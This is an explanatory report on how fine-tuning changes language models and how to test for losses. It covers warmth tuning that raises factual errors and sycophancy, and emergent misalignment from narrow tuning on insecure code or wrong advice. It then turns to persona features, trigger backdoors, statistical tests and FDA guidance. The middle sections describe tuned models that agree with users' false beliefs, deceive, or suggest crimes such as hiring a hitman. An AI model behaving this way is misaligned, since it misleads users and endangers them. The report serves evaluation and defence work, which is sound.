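The customer often does the last stage of tuning, and may want a friendlier support assistant or a model that writes code in the company's style. Neither aim concerns facts, so the customer may check only whether the tone is right or the code runs. Research suggests that these checks aren't enough. Models tuned to sound warmer made more factual errors, and models tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

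### Errors after tuning for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tuned five finished chat models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer tone. According to the instructions in the team's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to preserve all factual details and add little text, but also validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages, about 1.4%, with the originals, so a few corrections may have become softer without anyone noticing.

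The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on the warm answers. The models' warmth rose sharply during the first two epochs and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the checkpoints saved after the second epoch. The test had 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam cases, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative), and 125 about disinformation and conspiracy theories. The models gave free-form answers. GPT-4o graded them, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones.

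The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes harder conditions than the plain questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's press statement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), gives this range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase rather than a difference in percentage points.

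Many of the wrong answers were evasive. When a user asked whether the moon landings were real, an original model said yes and pointed to the evidence, while a warm one said that opinions differ. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary by the researchers, reports that a warm model called the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack "an interesting response", while most models dismiss the idea.

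Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user's feelings, situation or relationship with the model to each question. Some versions also included a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was in each case.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
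| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows for wrong beliefs combine two effects. Warm models already made about seven points more errors when the user expressed no belief, and a wrong belief widened that gap by only about four points. Tuning for warmth therefore made the models somewhat more likely to agree with a user's mistake, but this accounts for the smaller part of the loss.

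The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A customer who checked only these general capability scores would have missed the problem in the other four models.

The warm models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as before. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that it did so in other models tuned for warmth.

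### Warmth or just more fine-tuning?

Any extra fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth was responsible for the warm models' errors. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Across all conditions, the cold models made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was significant in 79% of comparisons.

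This rules out the conversations themselves and further training alone as the cause in these three models. It does not completely isolate warmth, because a cold answer is also more direct, and directness may help a model contradict a user. The cold version of GPT-4o became unstable at the warm version's learning rate, so the team used a lower one, which makes that comparison weaker than the other two.

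Length does not explain the errors either. The warm models' answers were shorter than the originals' (734 characters compared with 877), and after adjusting for length the increase in errors was still 6.99 points. So Singhal and colleagues' explanation for Med-PaLM, that longer answers leave more room for mistakes, can't apply here.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged the conclusion in October 2026 with the paper *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added a control that the Oxford team had left out, training on the original answers with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about eight billion weights each: Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. A further version used an "adaptive" tone that depended on the subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the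 three models.

| Test | Before tuning | Original answers | Warm answers | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| TriviaQA | 56.3 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 48.3 |
| MedQA | 64.3 | 59.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 |

Accuracy fell by four to eight points in every version, and the warmth of the answers made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the single questions in the tests.

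Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations as the Oxford team. The Oxford team ran its cold control only on larger models, and its smallest model was the one that lost general knowledge. Perhaps small models lose accuracy with any further training of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly when the new answers are warm.

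Shi and colleagues also used a different test format. They presented TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, on which Ibrahim and colleagues had found little damage except in their smallest model. The newer study also had little chance of detecting an increase in sycophancy, because its three models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of cases before any tuning, and their scores could hardly fall further.

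One of Shi and colleagues' own results suggests that warmth does have a cost. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from the training portions of ten data sets similar to the tests, and wrote every answer in either a uniformly warm tone or an adaptive one. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, scores changed as follows:

| Model | Before tuning | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
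|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The prompts were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from how the answers were written. With 125 questions, DeepSeek's seven-point gap could be chance, but Qwen's 29-point gap is too large for that. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, however, the uniformly warm version did as well as the adaptive one or slightly better. Warmth may harm a model's knowledge less than its tendency to state that knowledge.

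To check whether rewriting answers in a warmer tone made a particular model less accurate, a customer can train a second copy on the same conversations with the original answers. If only the warm copy loses accuracy, the rewriting caused the loss. If both copies lose the same amount, changing the tone of the examples won't help, and the customer should look at the amount and type of training data instead.

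### Keeping a warm tone without the errors

One possible remedy is to adapt the tone to the question. In the smaller data set, answers were direct for mathematics and legal questions, firm when users stated false opinions, professional for medical questions, and warm for emotional problems. Models trained on these examples lost much less accuracy than models trained on the conversations. But the examples came from the training portions of data sets similar to the tests, so practice with the question format may explain some of the advantage. The adaptive models also sounded less empathetic. Across three models and six automatic measures of empathy, the uniformly warm version scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons.

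Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as answers by skilled therapists. They have not tested this, but it seems sensible, since a model trained only on warm agreement has no example of how to correct someone kindly.

A written prompt is easier to undo than fine-tuning, but it can still reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three original models the warmth instructions as a prompt and found smaller and less consistent losses than after tuning, but performance fell by up to 14 points when the user also stated a wrong belief. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a similar prompt, and its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Of the eight prompts they tried, the best TriviaQA score came from one that asked for warmth only when the user's message was emotional, and for directness on factual questions. A company that wants a friendlier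 assistant should probably try such a prompt before it pays for fine-tuning.

### Narrow bad examples and harmful answers elsewhere

Tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested that a bored user take expired medicines and that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

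They measured it with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o judged how harmful each answer was, and the team excluded incoherent answers. The tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50% after tuning, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 showed almost no harmful answers. The team had selected these questions, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the harm is broad but affects some questions far more than others.

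Two control models did not become harmful. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as the harmful model, but with the requests changed so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. The flaws alone therefore can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. Models they trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not volunteer harmful ideas in answer to innocent questions.

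Training on wrong advice has the same effect as training on insecure code, which makes the finding more relevant to a company that tunes a model on support or health answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly harmful, but training on the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad advice about car repairs suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obvious ones, and they are harder for a reviewer to spot.

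These experiments used data in which every answer was wrong, and language models had written nearly all of it. When Wang and colleagues trained on answers written by people, they found broad harm only when the tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company with a few mistakes in its support archive therefore faces much less risk than the headline rates suggest.

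Emergent misalignment mainly produces inappropriate content, but it can also affect factual accuracy. Models trained on insecure code differed markedly from the control models on TruthfulQA and were more likely to deceive.

### Why the harm spreads

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into millions of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Their procedure had four steps:

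1. Run the original and the tuned model on the same 44 questions and record the average activity of each feature.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much their activity increased after tuning, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Strengthen each candidate artificially in the original model and see whether its answers become harmful. Weaken it in the tuned model and see whether the harm disappears.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

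Ten features passed the third step. The one with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens one of the many kinds of character that the base model learned to imitate during its original training. When the fine-tuning examples consist of bad advice about cars, strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes all the examples more probable at once, which lowers the training loss quickly. The same character also has views on marriage and money, which appear when someone asks about them. The interference described earlier, in which learning a new fact disturbs similar old ones, would not explain why training on car advice affects answers about money.

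Later work supports the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an ordinary model's answers harmful, and other interventions returned tuned models almost to their original rates of harmful answers. The texts that matched these features were often about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which used random directions as a control, adds evidence that the relevant directions exist before any harmful tuning. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model that had never been instruction-tuned, which is consistent with this.

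Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors. A single safety score would combine these two effects, even though a tuned model could pass a test for malicious answers and still give wrong ones.

### Remedies for narrow tuning

Stopping training early helps limit the loss of known facts, but it does not work well here. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B every ten steps. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to answer the unrelated questions differently from models trained on secure code, while both were still improving at the coding task. A customer who stopped before the harm appeared would have a model that had not finished learning the task. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found none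 that gave strong models with less harm at a similar training loss.

Diluting the bad examples helps, but the safe proportion depends on the data and the model. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but with subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six versions of Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at 18% ± 8%. In most families, smaller models seem less prone to misalignment, so this result may not hold for a large one.

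The damage is easy to reduce once found. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps, with four good examples per step. With secure code, the rate of harmful answers fell to 0.1%. With correct health advice, it fell to 0.5%, though this model remained more likely to write insecure code. Some other bad behaviors did not fully return to their original level even after 180 steps, so a repaired model needs the complete set of tests again. Checking the examples before training is better, and Wang and colleagues recommend prioritizing data used near the end of training.

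### What to test after a cosmetic change

A customer who has changed only the tone or one narrow skill should still repeat the factual tests from before the stage, with open answers. The standard questions also need a few variations, because the largest losses appeared in conditions that ordinary tests leave out. For the burn question, the versions could be:

- "What should I do about a small burn from a hot pan?"
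- The same question, followed by "I feel so stupid and sad about this."
- The same question, followed by "I think butter helps."
- The question with both additions.

The emotional sentence should come before the question in half the cases. In Shi and colleagues' tests, one tuned Llama model lost 3.1 points on mathematics when the emotional sentence came first and 6.9 when it came last. The original checkpoint has to answer the same versions, since emotion can also affect a model not tuned for warmth. The original Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning questions fell from 43% to 29% when users sounded emotional, partly because it sometimes referred them to crisis services instead of answering.

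These tests would not find emergent misalignment, so the customer should add:

| Test | Reason |
|---|---|
| Several dozen open questions unrelated to the training data, with many answers to each | Harm appears on some questions and not on others |
| The same questions in the output format of the training examples | GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in a code format |
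| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound similar | Refusals can weaken, or spread to questions the model should answer |
| Prompts with unusual words or codes that recur in the training data | Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger |

When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, even models that had seemed unaffected gave some harmful answers. A company that trains a model to return structured data should therefore test it on open questions in that structure as well as in plain text. The fourth test is especially useful if some of the examples came from outside the company, because someone could have planted a trigger in them.

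### Who can run which tests

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, neither of them can do all the checking alone. The customer holds the data and knows what users will ask and what a correct answer looks like, but can study the model only through its answers. The developer holds the weights and can look inside the model, but usually can't tell whether an answer about the customer's products is right.

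The service also limits what the customer can control. When Ibrahim and colleagues tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, they could only scale the learning rate by a multiplier and could not see the rate itself. The service trained all the weights, while they used LoRA for the open models. A customer can choose the examples, the number of epochs and sometimes the checkpoint, but cannot use methods such as self-distillation unless the developer offers them.

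A developer with access to the weights can notice problems that don't yet show in the model's answers. When only 5% of the examples in Wang and colleagues' mixtures were bad, the toxic persona feature became more active, although the model still gave no harmful answers in the test. A developer could run this check on every tuned model without knowing the customer's business. But it works best for problems that someone has already identified, since the researchers knew what kind of behavior they were looking for. It would not find a wrong product price or an outdated dose.

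Screening the customer's data for dangerous material is not enough. A filter for violence or hate would miss the insecure code and the subtly wrong advice, and a warm answer contains nothing to filter out. Finding these problems requires someone who can judge whether the examples are correct, and then a test of the tuned model.

The developer could run the tests that are the same for every customer: refusals, open questions on unrelated subjects and the internal check. The customer could use its own questions to test facts, tone and agreement with false beliefs, and compare the tuned model's answers with those saved from the exact version it started from. They should share their results with each other. A customer who learns that the toxic persona feature has become more active knows to recheck the examples, and a developer who hears that many customers' models are losing accuracy can look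 for a fault in the service. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that existing rules for managing AI risks still concentrate on testing before release, when the customer's version does not yet exist.

A customer with an open-weight model has both the weights and the data, so it can run every test, but it has nobody else to rely on. A small company that lacks the skill to examine a model's internal features can still ask the open questions, read the answers and keep the untuned checkpoint in service until it has the results.

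## Deciding whether a loss is real and whether to go on

After almost any tuning stage, some scores will be lower than before. Some of these drops are real losses, while others are due to chance in the particular questions, answers and raters in the test. To decide whether to go on, a developer has to estimate how large the real loss could be and compare it with the largest acceptable loss. Statistics can't determine what is acceptable, so the developer should set that limit before seeing any results.

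### Could the Med-PaLM difference be chance?

Clinicians found incorrect or inappropriate content in 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's 140 answers and 18.7% of Med-PaLM's. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each based on n answers, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

It measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the study with other questions of the same kind. Here it is 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

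2.6 ± 1.96 × 4.5 = −6.3 to +11.5 points.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a six-point fall in incorrect content to an eleven-point rise, so the study does not establish whether there was a loss. The difference divided by its standard error, called z, is 0.57, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

The same calculation gives a very different result for omissions, which fell from 47.6% to 15.3%. The interval for the fall runs from 22 to 43 points, and z is 6.2, far above 1.96.

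These figures are approximate, partly because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 140. Singhal and colleagues estimated their own intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original ratings and records how much the results vary. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) thinks the simpler formula is good enough for most tests with many questions.

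### How many answers a test needs

A larger study could detect a rise of 2.6 points. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference δ at the 5% level, a developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

answers from each model. With the Med-PaLM percentages, n is about 3,330, or 24 times the size of the actual study. With 140 answers per model, the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points.

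Many tests have too few questions to support the conclusions people draw from small score differences. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, comes with a warning that two scores from the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In an example with typical values, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and recommends that new tests have at least 1,000.

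When new questions are hard to find, the developer can reduce random variation by sampling several answers to each question. In another of Miller's examples, which uses 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More samples help only up to a point, because they don't remove the variation between questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behavior and, in one example, triples the variation between questions.

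### Comparing the two answers to each question

The formula above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but before-and-after tests normally use the same questions. A hard question tends to cause trouble for both checkpoints, and a paired test removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Suppose experts rate both checkpoints' answers to 600 questions:

| | After tuning: no false content | After tuning: false content |
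|---|---|---|
| Before tuning: no false content | 468 | 54 |
| Before tuning: false content | 30 | 48 |

The share with false content rises from 13% to 17%. Only the 84 questions with different verdicts affect this difference. Let b be the number of questions that got worse (54) and c the number that got better (30). Then

difference = (b − c) / n = 4.0 points,

SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n = 1.5 points.

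The interval is +1.0 to +7.0, which excludes zero. If the developer ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the interval would barely include zero, so the same ratings would look inconclusive.

The number of questions needed for a paired test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / δ²,

where d is the share of questions with different verdicts. If Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM differed on 15% of questions, about 1,740 questions put to both models would be enough to detect a rise of 2.6 points. That means rating about 3,480 answers instead of 6,660. With the original 140 questions, pairing would narrow the interval to about −3.8 to +9.0, still far too wide to settle the matter.

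Such a test compares two particular checkpoints. To find out whether a data set or method generally causes a loss, the developer needs several training runs, because another run on the same data could produce a better or worse model.

### Several raters and other related results

Several ratings of one answer are not independent observations, and neither are several claims from one answer or several versions of one question. If groups of m related results have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of about

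√[ 1 + (m − 1) · ρ ].

If three clinicians rate each of 140 answers and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.5, the 420 ratings give only as much information as 210 independent ones. If each answer contains 20 claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.1, the standard error is 1.7 times the one from a calculation that treats every claim as independent. On real tests, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one that assumes independence for a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and three times for a reading test with many questions about each passage.

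For a fixed number of ratings, rating more answers once is therefore usually better than rating fewer answers several times. Second and third raters still help because they can correct one rater's mistakes. If a rater notices 80% of the answers with false content and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a true rise of 2.6 points will appear as about 2.0. A majority vote of three such raters would measure it as about 2.3, if their mistakes are independent. A sensible compromise is to use one rater for most answers, three for a random sample, and extra raters for any answer that one person has marked as seriously wrong.

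The same person should rate both checkpoints' answers to a question. Otherwise a strict rater may happen to get more answers from the tuned model and make it look worse.

Before trusting the procedure, the developer can run it on two sets of answers from the same checkpoint. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test, along with cases where a change is known to exist. If the procedure repeatedly finds a loss between the two sets, there is a fault in the sampling, the grading or the standard error. The paper cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the correct standard error is twice the reported one, an apparently clear z of 2.6 is really 1.3.

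### Many measures at once

A developer who tests many measures will find some "significant" changes by chance. With 12 independent measures and no real change in any of them, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Holm's method corrects for this. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The fall in Med-PaLM's omissions would easily remain significant after this correction. The differences described earlier between Med-PaLM and its successor on the 140 consumer questions were no longer significant after a correction.

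Such a correction protects against false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect. Correcting for 50 unimportant measures could hide a loss on the one that matters. The developer should therefore name a few primary measures in advance, such as serious false content, serious omissions, short factual questions and agreement with false beliefs, and treat the rest as clues to investigate.

### Setting the largest acceptable loss

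A result of "no significant difference" should not count as a pass, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. If it did count, a developer could get a pass just by running a small test. For example, if tuning raised the share of answers with incorrect content from 16% to 24%, a study with 140 answers per model would miss the rise about 60% of the time.

A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the loss is small. The developer first fixes a margin M, the largest loss that would still be acceptable. The checkpoint passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is below M. With a margin of two points, possible results include:

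| 95% interval for the rise in false content | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to +1.4 | Pass |
| +0.3 to +1.7 | Pass, although there is a real loss |
| −6.3 to +11.5 (Med-PaLM) | Undecided |
| +0.5 to +4.1 | A real loss, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| +2.6 to +6.0 | Fail |

The second row shows that a statistically significant loss can be acceptable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* uses a related method, an equivalence test, to check that a score has not moved up or down past bounds fixed in advance. A developer checking for lost accuracy needs only the bound on how far accuracy can fall.

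The margin should depend on the consequences of the errors it allows. If an assistant answers 10,000 health questions a month, a margin of two percentage points allows up to 200 more answers with false content each month. The developer should ask whether that is tolerable and set a tighter margin for dangerous errors than for trivial ones. A two-point margin would be lenient for a problem that initially affects only 1% of answers, since it would allow the rate to triple.

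Tight margins require large tests. The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing if tuning has not changed the true rate.

| Margin | Verdicts differ on 5% of questions | Verdicts differ on 15% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 160 | 470 |
| 3 points | 440 | 1,310 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,940 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 11,800 |

A checkpoint with a small real loss needs even more. If the margin is two points and the true loss is one point, the required number is the same as in the last row, because the loss is only one point below the margin.

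If a checkpoint has to pass every primary measure, the developer need not correct for the number of measures, since one lucky result is not enough to get a bad model through. But good models fail more often as measures are added. With five independent measures and a 90% chance of passing each, a harmless stage passes all five only 59% of the time, which is another reason to keep the list short.

### Small losses that add up

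Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one lets a model get steadily worse. For example, if 16% of answers contain false content before tuning and each of three stages raises that share by 1.5 points, it reaches 20.5% by the end.

| Checkpoint | Share with false content | Rise since previous checkpoint | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.0% | | |
| Stage 1 | 17.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
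| Stage 2 | 19.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Stage 3 | 20.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If the tests are precise enough, all three stages pass when each is allowed to lose up to two points from the previous checkpoint, but the final model is 4.5 points worse than the starting model. Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model, using the same margin, would have stopped the process after the second stage. The developer may choose a wider margin for the total loss, but must set it before the first stage.

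A proper non-inferiority test compares the margin with the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss. A developer who uses the measured loss instead is more likely to pass a stage that lowers accuracy. With 2,940 questions, a stage with a true loss of 1.5 points would pass this weaker check about three times in four, and the proper test about one time in ten.

Comparing a checkpoint only with the starting checkpoint isn't enough either, because it can miss a loss at a later stage. On short factual questions, the final checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B did better than the one after supervised tuning, even though reinforcement learning had undone most of the gain from preference tuning. A developer should therefore compare every checkpoint with both the starting checkpoint and the previous one, and should keep the same starting checkpoint for later comparisons even after accepting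 a loss at one stage.

### From the result to a decision

Once the intervals are available, the developer can decide in this order:

1. Check the measurement. A changed prompt, a different judge, longer answers or more refusals can explain a drop. If one of them does, correct the procedure and grade both checkpoints again.
2. Pass the checkpoint if the upper end of every primary interval is below its margin, against both the previous checkpoint and the start.
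3. Collect more ratings if a result is undecided and the checkpoint is otherwise promising. Use the share of differing verdicts found so far to calculate how many.
4. Return to an earlier checkpoint if the loss is too large and a checkpoint saved earlier in the same stage keeps most of the benefit.
5. Change the data and repeat the stage if no saved checkpoint is good enough. The pattern of errors suggests where to look, such as facts the model didn't know, the models that wrote the preference pairs, or the tone of the answers.
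6. Accept the loss if it buys a stated gain that is worth more. Write down both, with their intervals and the name of the person who decided.

A developer who collects more ratings in batches, checks the results after each batch, and stops as soon as they are favorable will pass too many bad models. When there is no real difference, checking five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive from the usual 5% to about 14%. The simplest protection is to plan a single extra round in advance and use 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96 for both intervals.

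Choosing the best of several checkpoints creates a similar problem, so the final test needs questions that played no part in the choice.

### Weighing omissions against false content

Med-PaLM is a natural candidate for the last option, because tuning greatly reduced omissions while false content may have increased. Because problems differ in seriousness, the comparison can start with those that the clinicians considered of great clinical significance:

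| Problem of great clinical significance | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Change per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 8.3% | 10.7% | +24 |
| Omission | 19.6% | 6.4% | −132 |

Let w be how many times worse a serious piece of false content is than a serious omission. The net change in harm, measured in omissions, is

net change = w × (change in false content) + (change in omissions).

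A negative result favors the tuned model. The two changes cancel out at w = 132/24 = 5.5, so tuning seems worthwhile unless false content is more than five times as bad. But both changes are uncertain, and a larger w magnifies the uncertainty about false content. Treating the two changes as independent, the results are:

| Weight of false content (w) | Net change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
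| 1 | −10.8 | −21.1 to −0.5 |
| 2 | −8.4 | −24.2 to +7.4 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −36.4 to +34.0 |

The case for tuning is clear only if false statements and gaps are about equally bad. For health advice, a weight above 1 on false statements is reasonable, because someone who notices a gap can ask a further question but has little reason to doubt a false statement in a confident answer. But a patient who never learns that a symptom needs urgent treatment won't know what to ask.

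The clinicians' direct estimates of possible harm provide another check, because raters could consider omissions and false content together. These estimates fell sharply after tuning.

On this evidence, a developer could reasonably accept Med-PaLM over Flan-PaLM as the starting point for further work. The developer would record both the gain (132 fewer serious omissions per 1,000 answers) and the possible loss (a rise in serious false content of up to 9.3 points, the upper end of its interval). The developer should then try to reduce false content in the next stage, still using Flan-PaLM's rate as the baseline. Releasing the model to patients would be a separate decision that requires a much narrower interval and a comparison with the advice patients get now.

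### Is it wasteful to test every stage?

Users receive only the final model, so a developer might reasonably test it thoroughly and skip the earlier checkpoints. A stage that lowers a score can also prepare the model for a later gain, as the length limit in Olmo 3's preference tuning did for mathematics. And expert ratings take a long time. If a clinician needs five minutes per answer, rating answers to the 2,940 questions needed for a two-point margin takes 490 hours for two checkpoints, and 1,225 hours for the starting model and the checkpoints after four stages.

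Testing each stage helps to find the cause of a loss, but a developer who saves every checkpoint can instead test the earlier ones only if the final model fails. This requires much less testing when most models pass, but it can miss a loss that a later gain hides. For example, the final Olmo 3.1 model would have passed, so nobody would have looked for the stage that made it worse at recalling facts.

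The other benefit is cheaper reversal. Suppose there are four stages that cost the same to run, and a fault is equally likely in each. If the developer discovers it only at the end, the faulty stage and everything after it must be repeated, which is 2.5 stages on average. With a test after every stage, only one has to be repeated. If the chance of a fault somewhere in the process is q, the cost of running one stage is T, and the extra test after each of the first three stages costs C, early testing pays for itself when

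1.5 · q · T > 3 · C, or C < q · T / 2.

If the chance of a fault is 20%, each intermediate test should cost less than a tenth as much as a training stage. Automatic tests easily meet this limit in a long reinforcement learning run, but a full expert evaluation may not. A company that adds one small stage of its own may spend less on training than on testing, and the test of that stage is the final test anyway.

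These calculations support running small tests throughout tuning and thorough ones near the end. The following schedule assumes that verdicts differ on 10% of short questions and 15% of long answers.

| When | Test | Smallest change it reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| Every saved checkpoint | 300 short factual questions, graded automatically | About 5 points |
| End of every stage | 2,000 short questions, graded automatically | About 2 points |
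| End of every stage | Expert reads both answers to 50 questions | About 15 points |
| After a warning sign | More questions of the affected kind | Depends on the number added |
| Candidate for release | Full expert rating on reserved questions | Set by the chosen margin |

The end-of-stage tests should also include automatic claim checks on long answers. An expert needs only about eight hours to read 50 pairs, and the reading can reveal a new kind of error that no automatic test was designed to find, though it can't show that a loss is small. Intermediate tests can usually serve as warnings, and the strict margins can be reserved for the release candidate and any stage that would be very expensive to repeat.

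### What regulators ask for after a model changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for the comparisons described here, but only for software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting each one separately.

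The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends testing a newly modified device against "both the original device" and "the last modified version of the device", and assessing the cumulative effect of all planned modifications. Manufacturers should set acceptance criteria in advance. They should also state that they will record any failure to meet the criteria that they can't resolve, and will not implement that modification. They may repeat the test if they find that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

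An appendix lists questions for manufacturers to consider. One is how they will test that performance in one area "does not result in unacceptable degrading performance in another". Med-PaLM's omissions and false content present this problem. Other questions concern sample size, disagreement between clinicians and repeated use of the same test data.

The document states that these recommendations are not binding. They apply to modifications of a device, so a manufacturer that ran three tuning stages before a single update could test the model only after the last stage. The FDA's August 2025 edition has replaced this one, and the agency's summary describes the same main parts: the planned modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the new edition also explains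 when a modification still requires a new submission.

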